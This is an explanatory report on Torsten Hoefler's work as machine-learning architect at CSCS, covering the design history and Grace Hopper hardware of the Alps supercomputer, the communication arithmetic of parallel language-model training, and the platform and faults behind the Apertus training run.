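# Torsten Hoefler's work on the Alps supercomputer and large-scale AI training at CSCS

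## Hoefler's post at CSCS and his part in the design of Alps

Torsten Hoefler is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, where he works on making very large computers fast. On 1 September 2023 he also became chief architect for machine learning at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which ETH Zurich runs. The centre's largest machine is Alps, an HPE Cray EX system with 10,752 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, which ranked seventh in the world in November 2024. Hoefler's documented work on Alps is on making it usable for training AI models. He did not do most of the design, as CSCS had announced the manufacturer and the family of chips more than two years before his appointment.

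### What a supercomputer does when it trains a model

A supercomputer is a large number of computers that work on one problem together. Each computer, called a node, has its own processors and memory, and Alps has about 4,000 nodes. Most of the computing power comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they also suit neural networks, which mostly multiply and add big tables of numbers. The interconnect is the network that joins the nodes.

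In *Defining the Future of AI*, Hoefler explained parallel computing to Lim using the example of sorting a thousand numbers. One person would struggle, but a hundred people can sort ten each. Somebody then has to merge the hundred short lists, which means passing data around. On a supercomputer, that data crosses the interconnect, and with thousands of GPUs, moving it can take longer than the calculation itself.

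Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage in making a language model, repeats such a cycle many times. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different piece of text. It predicts each next word or word fragment, compares the prediction with the real text, and computes a small correction to each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The GPUs then add up their corrections, apply the same total, and start the next step with identical copies. This addition is a collective communication, an exchange in which many processors combine or share data, and no GPU can finish the step until it has the total.

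### Hoefler's research

In March 2025 Hoefler won the Prize in Computing of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM president Yannis Ioannidis said that many of his methods, some from his student days, "remain the definitive way to program massively parallel systems today". The best known concern the adding-up step. Programs on different nodes exchange data through a standard set of commands, the Message Passing Interface (MPI). Turing Award winner Jack Dongarra, quoted in the IEEE Computer Society's *Hoefler Receives IEEE CS Sidney Fernbach Award* (2022), credited Hoefler with helping to write the standard's chapters on collective communication and process topologies, and with introducing nonblocking collective operations.

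In a blocking operation, a processor sends its numbers and waits for the sum, while in a nonblocking operation it can continue with calculations that don't need the sum and collect it later. This suits AI training well because a GPU computes its corrections layer by layer, from the model's output back towards its input, so the exchange for the last layers can run while the GPU is still computing corrections for the earlier ones. Hoefler told ACM (2024) that the communication libraries used in AI training, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, are essentially small versions of MPI, and that nonblocking collectives are now their "bread and butter".

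A model too big for one GPU has to be split across several. Hoefler and Tal Ben-Nun wrote a survey that combined three ways of dividing the work into a single scheme. Copies of the model can process different data (data parallelism), different layers can run on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism), or several GPUs can share one large calculation within a layer (operator parallelism). Hoefler says the name "3D parallelism" for the combination came out of this work, at Microsoft.

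The division of labour also determines what sort of network the machine needs. In *Congratulations to 2024 ACM Prize in Computing Recipient Torsten Hoefler*, the HLF Foundation singles out PERCS, Slim Fly and HammingMesh among Hoefler's network designs. Most AI training traffic stays within a small part of the network, which lets HammingMesh put the expensive bandwidth where the traffic is.

Hoefler has also worked on quantization and sparsification, which reduce the computation a model needs. Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. In an interview with Russo (2025), he said that he and his collaborators pioneered a method in 2017 that used 4 or 8 bits for some parameters, instead of the default 32, and made training ten times faster. Sparsification leaves out the connections in a network that matter little for the problem at hand. Hoefler puts the gains from all this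 work, most of it done with others, at a factor of 10 to 1000, a range too wide to be of much use in judging a particular machine.

### How Alps came about

Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, traces Alps to a 2015 peer review of the centre. He recalled in Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer* that the reviewers praised Piz Daint, the centre's GPU-based supercomputer at the time, but told CSCS to turn to the problems of data and complex scientific workflows. At an NVIDIA conference covered by HPCwire, he said that at about the same time CSCS had the idea of running the software of the Large Hadron Collider's computing grid on Piz Daint, alongside the ordinary simulations. That took several years of largely manual work because Piz Daint's architecture did not allow for a second software environment.

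The plan was for Alps to have that flexibility from the start. Several kinds of processors and storage would share one network, and CSCS would group them into specialised clusters for different users. *Using Acceleration as a Service (XaaS)*, a set of slides from September 2025 by Bianco, Hoefler and colleagues, attributes the idea to eight people and gives the place and date as Seattle, 4–5 October 2019. The list begins with Sadaf Alam, then at CSCS, and ends with Schulthess, and it does not include Hoefler.

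Bianco and colleagues also name the two use cases that set the specification, neither of which is AI training. One came from climate and weather research, which they considered the most complete example of a "big data" problem because the data are large, arrive fast, vary in kind and reliability, and have to yield something of value. The other came from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a national laboratory whose X-ray, neutron and muon sources serve visiting scientists. PSI needed to run its own user programme on part of Alps, with its own accounts and schedules, as if that part were a computer on its own site. This arrangement, called multi-tenancy, requires strict separation between users who share the same hardware.

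Schulthess dates the decision to go this way to around 2018 or 2019. Cray, which HPE acquired in 2019, won CSCS's procurement. CSCS then compared NVIDIA's processors with AMD's and eventually bought both. In DCD's *Switzerland's CSCS to replace Piz Daint supercomputer with new software-defined Cray system*, Schulthess described the change at the time as replacing several separate computers with one infrastructure. The first cabinets were installed in October 2020, according to CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*. They held 1,024 nodes with AMD CPUs and no GPUs.

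Six months later, AI became the main theme of the publicity. On 12 April 2021, CSCS (2021), HPE and NVIDIA jointly announced what they expected to be the world's most powerful AI-capable supercomputer, an HPE Cray EX with NVIDIA GPUs and NVIDIA's new Grace processor. They promised that it would train GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, in two days. The ambition to train language models on Alps therefore predates Hoefler's post, although the two founding use cases were in other fields.

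The partners planned to have the system online in 2023 but missed that date by about a year. The first 64 blades, the trays that carry the Grace Hopper nodes, reached Lugano on 24 January 2024, and the last of 1,344 arrived on 5 June. CSCS accepted the machine in July, and ETH Zurich inaugurated it on 14 September 2024.

In March 2023 Schulthess still spoke of "about 5,000" Grace Hopper modules, but CSCS ended up with 10,752. In the period between these two figures, Hoefler was appointed, and ETH Zurich and its sister school EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative, their programme to develop open AI models on Alps, in August 2023. Neither Schulthess's later interview nor the centre's installation history gives a reason for the increase or links it to Hoefler.

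### The appointment

Hoefler joined the centre's Architecture and Technology workgroup to help shape its machine learning strategy, according to the CSCS announcement of his appointment (Ulmer, 2023). He kept his chair and his laboratory at ETH Zurich. Schulthess cautioned that researchers had yet to show how reliable machine learning was in science and how far it could complement or replace classical simulation. Hoefler was less cautious and spoke of the beginning of a revolution that would reach all areas of life. He wanted to make the new methods as easy as possible for computational scientists to use.

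Early in 2024, with the Grace Hopper nodes about to arrive, Hoefler described his role modestly, telling Lim that he was "assisting CSCS's senior architect Stefano Schuppli in architecting this system" so that it could train large language models like Meta's LLaMA, as well as large models for weather, climate and health. The processors and network had been chosen long before. Everything researchers use after logging in was still undecided, including the software environment, the storage, and the tools for diagnosing slow training runs and identifying failed nodes.

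The publications fit this account. Hoefler is one of 13 authors on *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic et al., 2025), which describes the problems AI researchers had met on Alps since early access began in 2023 and the services CSCS was building in response. He is not an author of the main paper on the architecture, *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure*, by Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess (2025). They credit the CSCS team as a whole, whose engineering side alone numbers about 100 people, and among partners and former colleagues they thank only Sadaf Alam by name, for having "significantly shaped" the development of Alps. Alam was also the lead author of a 2023 paper on vClusters, the software-defined clusters into which CSCS divides the machine.

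The author lists agree with what Hoefler himself said, though such lists are an imperfect guide because someone who advises on strategy can change a design without co-writing a paper about it.

### The case for an earlier influence

By 2023, according to Ulmer, Hoefler had for years been an important link between CSCS and researchers in physics, climate and materials science, above all through the Platform for Advanced Scientific Computing (PASC). In PASC projects, scientists work with mathematicians, computer scientists and hardware makers to rework their programs so that they run faster and use less energy on new machines. Hoefler's publications with CSCS staff included a 2019 paper with Joost VandeVondele and others on near-optimal matrix multiplication across many processors. Before coming to Zurich, he had led performance modelling for Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of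 Illinois.

There is no evidence that CSCS did so in the procurement. Schulthess does not mention Hoefler in his account of it. Hoefler's name is also missing from the 2021 announcement and from ETH Zurich's *'Alps' supercomputer inaugurated* (2024), but that means little, because press releases quote ministers and directors. His absence from the 2019 list and from the acknowledgements of Martinasso and colleagues counts for more, because a technical contributor would expect to appear there.

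In October 2022, almost a year before Hoefler's appointment, the IEEE Computer Society wrote that many ideas from his group "form core components for constructing, running, and programming supercomputers such as the Alps system". Hoefler told Russo that some principles from his work on interconnects are "now the basis of supercomputers like 'Alps'".

Hoefler's part in designing the network hardware is difficult to determine. Alps uses Slingshot, which Cray designed, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Slingshot Interconnect* (De Sensi, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2020). Hoefler co-wrote that study with two colleagues from ETH Zurich and two HPE engineers. They measured Slingshot and found that heavy traffic from one program slowed down others less than on Cray's previous network. Martinasso and colleagues cite the study as their reference for the Alps network, which makes Hoefler an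 authority on the network but does not show that he helped design it. He has also consulted for Cray on high-performance networking, so he may have contributed to Slingshot, but De Sensi and colleagues do not mention it.

The claim holds up better for software. Schuppli and colleagues give AI users of Alps tuned settings for NCCL, the kind of library that Hoefler calls a small MPI, and training jobs there depend on collective operations at every step. Alps therefore relies on his earlier work, but so does every other large AI machine. Dongarra remarked that Hoefler's code runs on essentially all clusters and supercomputers, and such a general influence cannot count as a part in the design of Alps.

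### Other roles

Hoefler holds positions outside ETH Zurich and CSCS that bear on what he says about AI hardware. *Torsten Hoefler's Home Page* lists him as a long-term consultant to Microsoft on large-scale AI and networking. His work there has included Maia, Microsoft's own AI chip and an alternative to the NVIDIA chips in Alps. The chip company Axelera AI lists him in *Torsten Hoefler* as a scientific adviser on research and development.

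He also helped to start the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group developing a new network standard for AI and scientific computing, and in 2024 he co-chaired its transport working group. The group works on how to route data through very large networks, manage congestion and recover lost data. When Hoefler told Lim that current networks are too slow for training large language models, he was speaking both as an expert on the problem and as someone helping to write the proposed replacement.

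## The Grace Hopper hardware and network, and how they suit AI training

Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA Grace Hopper (GH200) modules in 2,688 nodes, with four modules per node. Data moves fastest inside a module, more slowly between modules in the same node, and slowest between nodes. Anyone who trains a large model on Alps has to divide the work to fit those speeds, and much of Hoefler's published research on the machine consists of measuring them.

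### From chip to network

A GH200 joins a Grace CPU with 72 Arm cores to a Hopper GPU. On Alps, the GPU has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive, and the CPU has 128 GB of LPDDR5, which is slower and cheaper. On most machines with GPUs, data has to move from the CPU's memory to the GPU's before the GPU can work on it quickly. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues, 2024), which Hoefler co-wrote, explains how the GH200 avoids this. Its two chips share one page table, the index a processor uses to find where data is physically stored, so each chip can read and write the other's memory directly. The link between them has about seven times the bandwidth of a standard H100 GPU's PCIe connection.

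Each node has four modules and 4 × (96 + 128) = 896 GB of memory in a single address space. Each Hopper GPU has 18 NVLink connections of 25 GB/s, six to each of the other three GPUs, which gives each pair 150 GB/s in each direction. Data travels between nodes over Slingshot, and each module has its own 200 Gbit/s (25 GB/s) port.

| Connection | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| GPU to its own memory | 4,000 GB/s |
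| CPU to its own memory | 500 GB/s |
| CPU to GPU in the same module | 450 GB/s each way |
| GPU to another GPU in the same node | 150 GB/s each way |
| Module to the Slingshot network | 25 GB/s each way |

The Slingshot switches form a dragonfly network, which has many links within each group of switches and fewer links joining each group to the others. Of each switch's 64 ports, 16 connect to nodes, 31 to switches in the same group and 17 to other groups. A message can therefore cross the whole machine in a few hops.

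CSCS limits each module to 660 watts. At that limit, the 10,752 modules together draw about 7 megawatts, not counting the network, storage, cooling and other nodes.

In 2025, Martinasso and colleagues listed Alps's storage as 100 petabytes of hard disk, 3 petabytes of flash and a 1-petabyte system from the company VAST. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, put the flash at 5 petabytes and list a further 10 petabytes from VAST. AI training needs both flash and disk because it reads text in small pieces from scattered places, which suits flash, and periodically saves a complete copy of the model in one long write, which hard disks handle well.

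### What the 434 petaflops measure

Alps reached 434 petaflops, or 434 million billion calculations per second, on High-Performance Linpack, the test used to rank the world's supercomputers. The test solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Many simulations need that precision because their rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, and the Apertus team trained its models in BF16, a 16-bit format.

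The Hopper GPU is much faster at 16-bit arithmetic than at 64-bit. NVIDIA advertises 989 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) for 16-bit matrix multiplication and 67 for 64-bit. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives a 16-bit peak of 10,644 petaflops for the whole of Alps. That is about 25 times the Linpack result, but the comparison overstates the 16-bit advantage because the peak is a theoretical maximum and Linpack measures actual performance.

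Khalilov and colleagues measured the speed of one Alps GPU multiplying two 4 GB matrices. It reached 612 teraflops at 16 bits and 58 at 64 bits. Training is slower because the GPUs also do other work and wait for data. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the Apertus report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations. On 4,096 GPUs, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. These figures work out at about 325 teraflops per GPU, a third of the advertised peak and roughly half the 16-bit speed that Khalilov and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication alone.

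The second generation of the model did no better. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20 to 33 per cent of the peak for its 70-billion-parameter run, and notes that a GH200 can't reach that peak of 989 teraflops under the 660-watt limit. Even so, 4,096 GPUs at 325 teraflops each make 1,330 petaflops. That is three times the 434 petaflops the whole machine reaches in the Linpack test, from well under half of its GPUs, so the Linpack figure is a poor guide to how fast Alps trains a model.

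### Dividing a model among GPUs

At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 GB, more than one GPU's memory. Training needs several times that much memory, because the GPUs must also store the gradients (the corrections they compute for each parameter) and the running averages that smooth them. The Apertus team used all three forms of parallelism from Hoefler and Ben-Nun's survey.

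In tensor parallelism, called operator parallelism in the survey, each GPU computes part of a layer's result, and the GPUs have to combine their parts before they can continue. In Megatron-LM, the NVIDIA software that the Apertus team adapted, the GPUs do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. They have little other work to do in the meantime, so a slow link delays them all.

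In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs sends the next group only the output of its last layer, which is a small amount of data. However, GPUs sit idle for part of each step. The last group can't start until the first text reaches it. The gradient calculation then runs from the last group back to the first, so the last group finishes early and waits for the others.

Data parallelism runs many copies of this whole arrangement. The copies need to exchange data only once per step, when they add up their gradients.

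Using an earlier generation of NVIDIA servers, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) found in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that tensor parallelism works best within a single server, because the GPUs must exchange data for every small batch of text. The same holds on Alps, where a link inside a node is six times as fast as one between nodes. Coles and colleagues report that the Apertus team fixed tensor parallelism at four to match the number of GPUs in a node.

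Hernández-Cano and colleagues give eight pipeline stages for the 70-billion-parameter model in the phase that trained it to handle longer texts. The team adjusted the number from phase to phase, so the main run may have used a different one. If it also used eight stages of four GPUs, each copy of the model would take up 32 GPUs, and 4,096 GPUs would hold 128 copies. Together the copies process 16.8 million tokens per step, or 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each copy would process 32 sequences.

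The model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, so one tensor-parallel exchange for one sequence involves 67 MB. Each GPU handles ten of the 80 layers and takes part in 32 × 10 × 4 = 1,280 such exchanges per step, sending about 129 GB in total. This takes 0.9 seconds over NVLink at 150 GB/s, but would take more than 5 seconds over Slingshot at 25 GB/s, almost as long as the entire training step.

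### Adding up the gradients

The gradients have to cross the slower network because the 128 copies of the model sit in different nodes. Each GPU holds 1/32 of the model, about 2.2 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 4.4 GB at 2 bytes each. Raffi and colleagues use the same gradient size for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divided in the same way.

The usual method for large amounts of data is a ring all-reduce. The *n* GPUs that hold the same part of the model form a ring, and each cuts its gradients into *n* pieces. In every round, each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds it to its own. After *n* − 1 rounds, every GPU has the finished total for one piece. Another *n* − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring until everyone has all of them. Each GPU has then sent

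$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n} \times \text{the size of its gradients},$$

which is almost exactly twice the gradients, however many GPUs take part.

For 128 copies the formula gives 8.7 GB, which takes 0.35 seconds to send at 25 GB/s. The four GPUs of a node belong to four different rings and each has its own Slingshot port, so their traffic doesn't share a port. A full step lasts 16.8 million ÷ (4,096 × 723), or about 5.7 seconds, so adding up the gradients takes about 6 per cent of the step. Training programs often add gradients in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, which doubles the exchange to 0.7 seconds, or 12 per cent of the step.

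These times assume that the network runs at full speed, which it rarely does. But part of the exchange can overlap with calculation through the nonblocking operations that Hoefler helped to introduce, and the overlapping part adds no time to the step. Even if the model fitted into memory without tensor and pipeline parallelism, every GPU would have to send 280 GB per step. That would take 11 seconds, twice the length of the step.

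### What Hoefler and his co-authors measured on Alps

Khalilov and colleagues ran their tests on Santis, an early-access part of Alps, before the machine was complete. They wrote small programs in which the CPU or the GPU reads, writes or copies data in each of a node's memories, and compared the speeds with the theoretical limits. The GPU read its own CPU's memory at 93 per cent of the limit. It never got above 60 per cent when it had to go through another module to reach that module's CPU memory.

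In the 16-bit matrix multiplication used in AI, moving just one of the two matrices from GPU memory to CPU memory cut the speed from 612 teraflops to about 59, and moving both cut it to 36. Programmers can address all 896 GB of a node's memory as a single space, but only the 96 GB next to each GPU are fast enough for the main work of training.

Software could reduce performance even more. NVIDIA's standard copy command copied data within one GPU's memory at 1,448 GB/s if the program had reserved the space through NVIDIA's own function. If the program had reserved the same physical memory through the operating system, the command fell back on a slow method and ran at 5 GB/s. Khalilov and colleagues advise programmers to treat the node as four separate but well-connected modules, despite its shared memory. The software on Santis was provisional, so the exact speeds may have changed since.

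*Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication* (De Sensi, Pichetti and colleagues, 2024), another paper Hoefler co-wrote, compares the Alps network with those of two other European supercomputers, Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland. The team had access to only 512 Alps nodes, with 2,048 GPUs, and ran the tests with 4,096 GPUs on LUMI.

The basic test sent a message back and forth between two GPUs in different nodes. On Alps, a tiny message took 4.3 microseconds between nodes on the same switch and 5.6 microseconds between nodes in different dragonfly groups. Large messages reached 95 per cent of the theoretical speed on one switch and lost only 1 per cent of it between groups. On Leonardo the loss was 17 per cent, mainly because of traffic from other users. The location of a job's nodes therefore matters little on Alps, at least for a single pair of GPUs.

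Collective operations caused more problems. On Alps and LUMI, the NVIDIA and AMD communication libraries performed badly with their default settings. Letting them ignore the job scheduler's assignment of CPU cores made all-reduce up to six times as fast, and letting GPUs exchange data directly with more distant network ports gave a further threefold speedup. Even then, the speed of a 1 GiB all-reduce on Alps dropped sharply between 256 and 512 GPUs. De Sensi and colleagues did not find the cause, though they ruled out a switch to another algorithm. An all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, hung at 512 GPUs and above when it used NVIDIA's library.

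Two years later Raffi and colleagues, without Hoefler, tested Alps in production on a reserved block of 1,320 GPUs. Their benchmark performs the real data exchanges of a training job but replaces the calculations with pauses of the appropriate length. They could therefore run several simulated training jobs side by side and measure how much the jobs interfered with each other. Jobs that combined data, pipeline and tensor parallelism did not slow down on Alps when other jobs were running.

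Those jobs spent 40 to 60 per cent of their time communicating, far more than the estimates above suggest. This is partly because the benchmark bases the length of its pauses on NVIDIA's advertised peak. Real calculations take about three times as long, so communication makes up a smaller share of a real run. The batches were smaller too, at 16 sequences per copy of the model.

Raffi and colleagues also ran 2,000 all-reduce operations in a row. On LUMI the times settled after about 500, but on Alps they kept fluctuating. These fluctuations badly hurt the performance of plain data parallelism with a small model, which had little computation to hide the delays. The cause is uncertain, but the researchers suspect that the GPUs drift out of step with one another.

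### How much network a training job needs

*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026), on which Hoefler is the last of eight authors, uses a model to study how the same job would run on a faster or slower network, which measurements on Alps can't show. The researchers recorded real jobs in detail, including every data exchange and the calculations in between, and then computed how long each job would take at other network speeds.

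The model, LogGP, gives the time for a message of *m* bytes as

$$T = L + (m-1)\,G + 2o,$$

where *L* is the latency (the delay before the first byte arrives), *G* is the time per byte, and *o* is the fixed cost of sending or receiving. A training step contains many chains of calculations and messages that must happen in order, and the slowest chain sets the length of the step. As a function of latency, that length is

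$$T(L) = \max_k \,(C_k + \lambda_k L),$$

where λ is the number of messages between nodes on chain *k* and *C* is everything else on it. If λ is zero for the slowest chain, a little more latency does no harm.

Solving this for a whole recording at once takes too long. Bonato and colleagues noticed that training repeats a few kinds of exchange. One training step of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 202 collective operations per GPU, but only 15 different kinds. Solving each kind once reduced the computation from 83 minutes to under two, and changed the answer by less than 1 per cent.

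For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs of Alps, bandwidth mattered most. Raising it from 100 gigabits per second to 200, the speed of Alps, roughly halved the time per step. Increases up to 800 still brought large gains for their cost, which suggests that a model of this kind could use more bandwidth than Alps has. Going from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the price of the network for a small improvement. Latency had almost no effect below 100 microseconds, and on Alps it is about 4.

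If doubling the bandwidth halves the recorded job's time, that job must have spent nearly all of its time moving data. The Apertus run spent much less, since its gradients occupied the network for perhaps a tenth of each step. The recorded job must have moved far more data for each calculation, possibly because it used a smaller batch. Bonato and colleagues also report a slowdown of nearly 30 times at 20 gigabits per second, which is hard to reconcile with their own equations, because in the LogGP model cutting the bandwidth to a tenth can make a job at most ten times slower.

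The study's largest recording was of 4,096 GPUs training Grok-1, xAI's 314-billion-parameter model, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose network is four times as fast as that of Alps. Bandwidth made almost no difference to the predicted time per step, but raising the latency from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond increased it from about 11 to 31 seconds. Latency is not normally that high inside a data centre, but it can be between distant ones. Occasional delays had little effect. When 1 per cent of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5, the step took at most 1 per cent longer.

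All these times are lower bounds because the model leaves out congestion. The model also keeps GPU speed fixed, but faster GPUs would finish their calculations sooner and wait longer for the network.

### Hoefler's design principles and the machine CSCS has

In his research, Hoefler favours low-precision numbers, sparse models, and networks that offer a lot of cheap bandwidth over short distances. The design of Alps only partly reflects these ideas.

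The hardware suits AI training best in its support for low-precision arithmetic. The GPUs get most of their AI speed from 16-bit arithmetic, and they also support 8-bit. The Apertus team tried an 8-bit format late in training and gained about 26 per cent in speed, but after around 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply and the team went back to 16 bits. The hardware therefore supports more of the low-precision arithmetic Hoefler recommends than the main training run on Alps could use.

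Sparsity, too, depends more on the model than on the machine. Hopper GPUs can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, and any large AI machine can run a mixture of experts, a model such as Grok-1 that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Apertus is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Its developers looked into a mixture of experts but considered it too risky at the time.

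Alps has a dragonfly network, which was designed to serve all kinds of traffic over the whole machine, rather than HammingMesh, which Hoefler and colleagues designed for AI training. HammingMesh puts GPUs on boards in a grid, with cheap short links between neighbours, and connects the boards through switches along rows and columns. NVLink provides the plentiful local bandwidth that Hoefler argues for, but on Alps it connects GPUs only in groups of four. NVIDIA's newer racks, which Raffi and colleagues also tested, extend it to 72.

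Alps does not use Ultra Ethernet either, the standard that Hoefler is helping to write. Its Slingshot network also builds on Ethernet but is HPE's own product, and Alps was already in operation before the first version of the new standard came out. *ATLAHS* (Shen, Bonato and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Hoefler's group about simulating networks, still listed HammingMesh and Ultra Ethernet among the new designs that engineers would want to test in software before building.

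## The machine learning platform and the training of Apertus

AI researchers on Alps use the Machine Learning Platform, a part of the machine that has its own software and services and is run by CSCS. The platform's first very large job was pre-training Apertus, an open language model in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, between March and early August 2025.

### How CSCS divides Alps into vClusters

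CSCS's *Alps Clusters* defines a vCluster (versatile software-defined cluster) as a logical partition of the supercomputer. To its users, it looks like a separate machine. Cloud companies get a similar effect with virtual machines, but these reduce performance, so programs on Alps run directly on the hardware. Martinasso and colleagues describe three layers of software.

The lowest layer provisions the nodes. Each node has a label that shows which vCluster it belongs to. Engineers use a tool called Manta to start all nodes with the same label from an image that contains little more than the core of the operating system and the drivers.

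The service management layer installs the rest. It reads a text file of about 100 lines that lists 10 to 20 services and their versions. One of these services is usually Slurm, which queues users' jobs and assigns nodes to each job. Engineers change a running vCluster only by editing this file. A colleague reviews each edit, and an automated pipeline tests the new version on a few nodes before anyone updates the real vCluster. The layer also checks nodes before and after each job, restarts faulty ones and removes those that don't recover.

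The top layer is the user environment, which contains programming tools, software for running containers, and a web interface that lets researchers' own programs submit jobs.

To move a node to another vCluster, an engineer changes its label and triggers a reconfiguration. The service layer then removes the old services and installs the new ones. Coles and colleagues say engineers still have to start this process manually. During the Apertus run, CSCS used it to lend the project extra nodes before deadlines, and to keep training going slowly when other urgent work took up most of Alps. CSCS could also update other vClusters while leaving the Apertus nodes alone. The drawback is complexity. Martinasso and colleagues admit that small vClusters can be expensive to maintain and that engineers have to keep many different configurations in their heads.

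The Machine Learning Platform has two main vClusters, Clariden and Bristen. Clariden is used to train the large models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it had about 1,500 nodes during the Apertus run, more than half of all the Grace Hopper nodes on Alps. Bristen is a small cluster with older NVIDIA A100 GPUs, where researchers prepare data, evaluate models and run finished models. CSCS is moving Bristen from Slurm to Kubernetes, which better suits services that must stay available, such as a chatbot.

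### What AI researchers lacked

Users of a traditional supercomputer submit jobs to a queue and use software that the centre maintains. This suited AI researchers badly, according to Schuppli and colleagues. Many had never worked with a queue, and they wanted to choose their own fast-changing software. They also needed small services that run all the time, such as experiment trackers, but could run them only on expensive GPU nodes. When a large job slowed down or crashed, each team wrote its own scripts to find out why.

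CSCS addresses the software problem with containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Researchers bring their own container, often based on one from NVIDIA, and describe it in a short text file. When the job starts, the platform adds Alps's own GPU and network libraries so a container built elsewhere can use Slingshot at full speed. The Apertus team ran its training in such containers.

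CSCS also proposed a tool for checking nodes, because one bad node can slow down or stop a thousand-node job. The user adds a few quick tests to the start of the job, for example of GPU temperature, free memory and network speed, and sets a limit for each. If a node fails a test, the job either stops before it has wasted many GPU hours or continues without that node. It isn't clear how complete the tool was by the time of the Apertus run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the checks as part of the platform, but Coles and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that CSCS was still developing the central version and that several projects had built their own.

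A third tool measures how well a program uses its GPUs. The usual "GPU utilisation" figure is the share of time the GPU was doing anything, so it can be 100 per cent while most of the chip is idle. The new tool combines several measurements of how much of the chip is busy. Schuppli and colleagues present it as an early version, and much else in their paper is a proposal or prototype.

### Preparing the run

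The Apertus team first had to convert its text into tokens. This took only about 60 node hours, but it put so much load on the shared storage that other users had trouble reaching their files. The tokens filled 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files.

Another problem arose when researchers sent requests from CSCS to check which websites had opted out of AI crawling, so that they could respect the owners' wishes. The centre's connection is so fast (400 gigabits per second) that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If they had blocked CSCS's addresses, scientists in other fields would also have lost access to outside services. CSCS now forbids web crawling from Alps.

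The team began training the 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs and moved to 4,096 after 4.4 trillion tokens. It had planned to stop at 9 trillion tokens but continued to 15 trillion.

### Why large jobs expose rare faults

If a fault has a probability *p* on each node, and nodes fail independently, the chance that it hits a job on *n* nodes at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

CSCS engineers met a fault that became more likely on more nodes during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers. The software, VeRL, runs several copies of the model on each node, and every copy picks random port numbers, which serve as addresses for messages. Sometimes two copies on a node picked the same number. Coles and colleagues put the probability of this at about 0.6 per cent "at small scale" and roughly 78 per cent on 256 nodes. These figures agree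 if 0.6 per cent is the probability per node, since 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ is 0.786. The probability on ten nodes would then be about 6 per cent, so a developer could easily miss the fault in testing.

Pre-training had a similar fault. NVIDIA's container included a library that compiles parts of the program for the GPU when a job starts, and this library occasionally crashed. On a large job, at least one crash was almost certain, and the job failed to start. The team put a newer version into its own container.

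### Faults in memory

Training jobs ran out of GPU memory, on different nodes each time, because Linux was not written for the memory that CPU and GPU share on a GH200. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory, and on a GH200 it may put these file caches in the GPU's memory. It should clear them when a program needs the space, but a defect in the way the kernel and the NVIDIA driver worked together often prevented this. CSCS emptied the caches before each job and accepted a node only if at least 90 per cent of its GPU memory was available. The caches could still fill up during a long run, until NVIDIA corrected the defect in a later driver.

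The driver also had a feature that moved frequently used data from CPU to GPU memory. In some driver versions, this feature flooded certain CPU cores with interrupts, signals that make a core pause its current work. Any part of the training program running on those cores slowed down, which made the speed of the whole job unpredictable. CSCS turned the feature off until it could install a corrected driver.

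A third defect, in the Linux kernel, crashed whole nodes during long jobs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel approved for Alps still lacked it. Engineers got around the problem by changing the NVIDIA driver instead, which they could do more quickly.

### Faults in storage and the network

Training speed varied a lot between runs with identical settings. Once the team had dealt with other causes, most of the remaining variation came from the file system, which slowed down when other users' jobs used it heavily. The team moved the training text to flash storage and kept the saved copies of the model on hard disk. Training speed was much steadier afterward.

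The problem recurred with the 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model processes text faster. Each GPU processed about 6,960 tokens per second. Bianco and colleagues report that this run used 512 GPUs, so together they processed about 3.6 million tokens per second, more than the 3 million that 4,096 GPUs processed with the large model.

A network fault slowed collective operations, but only on large numbers of nodes. CSCS and its industry partners traced it to libfabric, the software through which programs use Slingshot. Slingshot sorts messages into traffic classes so that short control messages needn't wait behind bulk data. Libfabric sent one type of control message in the default class, where it got stuck whenever the network was congested. Libfabric versions 2.2 and later put these messages in the right class. The same fault may explain the sudden drop in all-reduce speed that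 De Sensi, Pichetti and colleagues measured on Alps in 2024, but Coles and colleagues do not make that connection.

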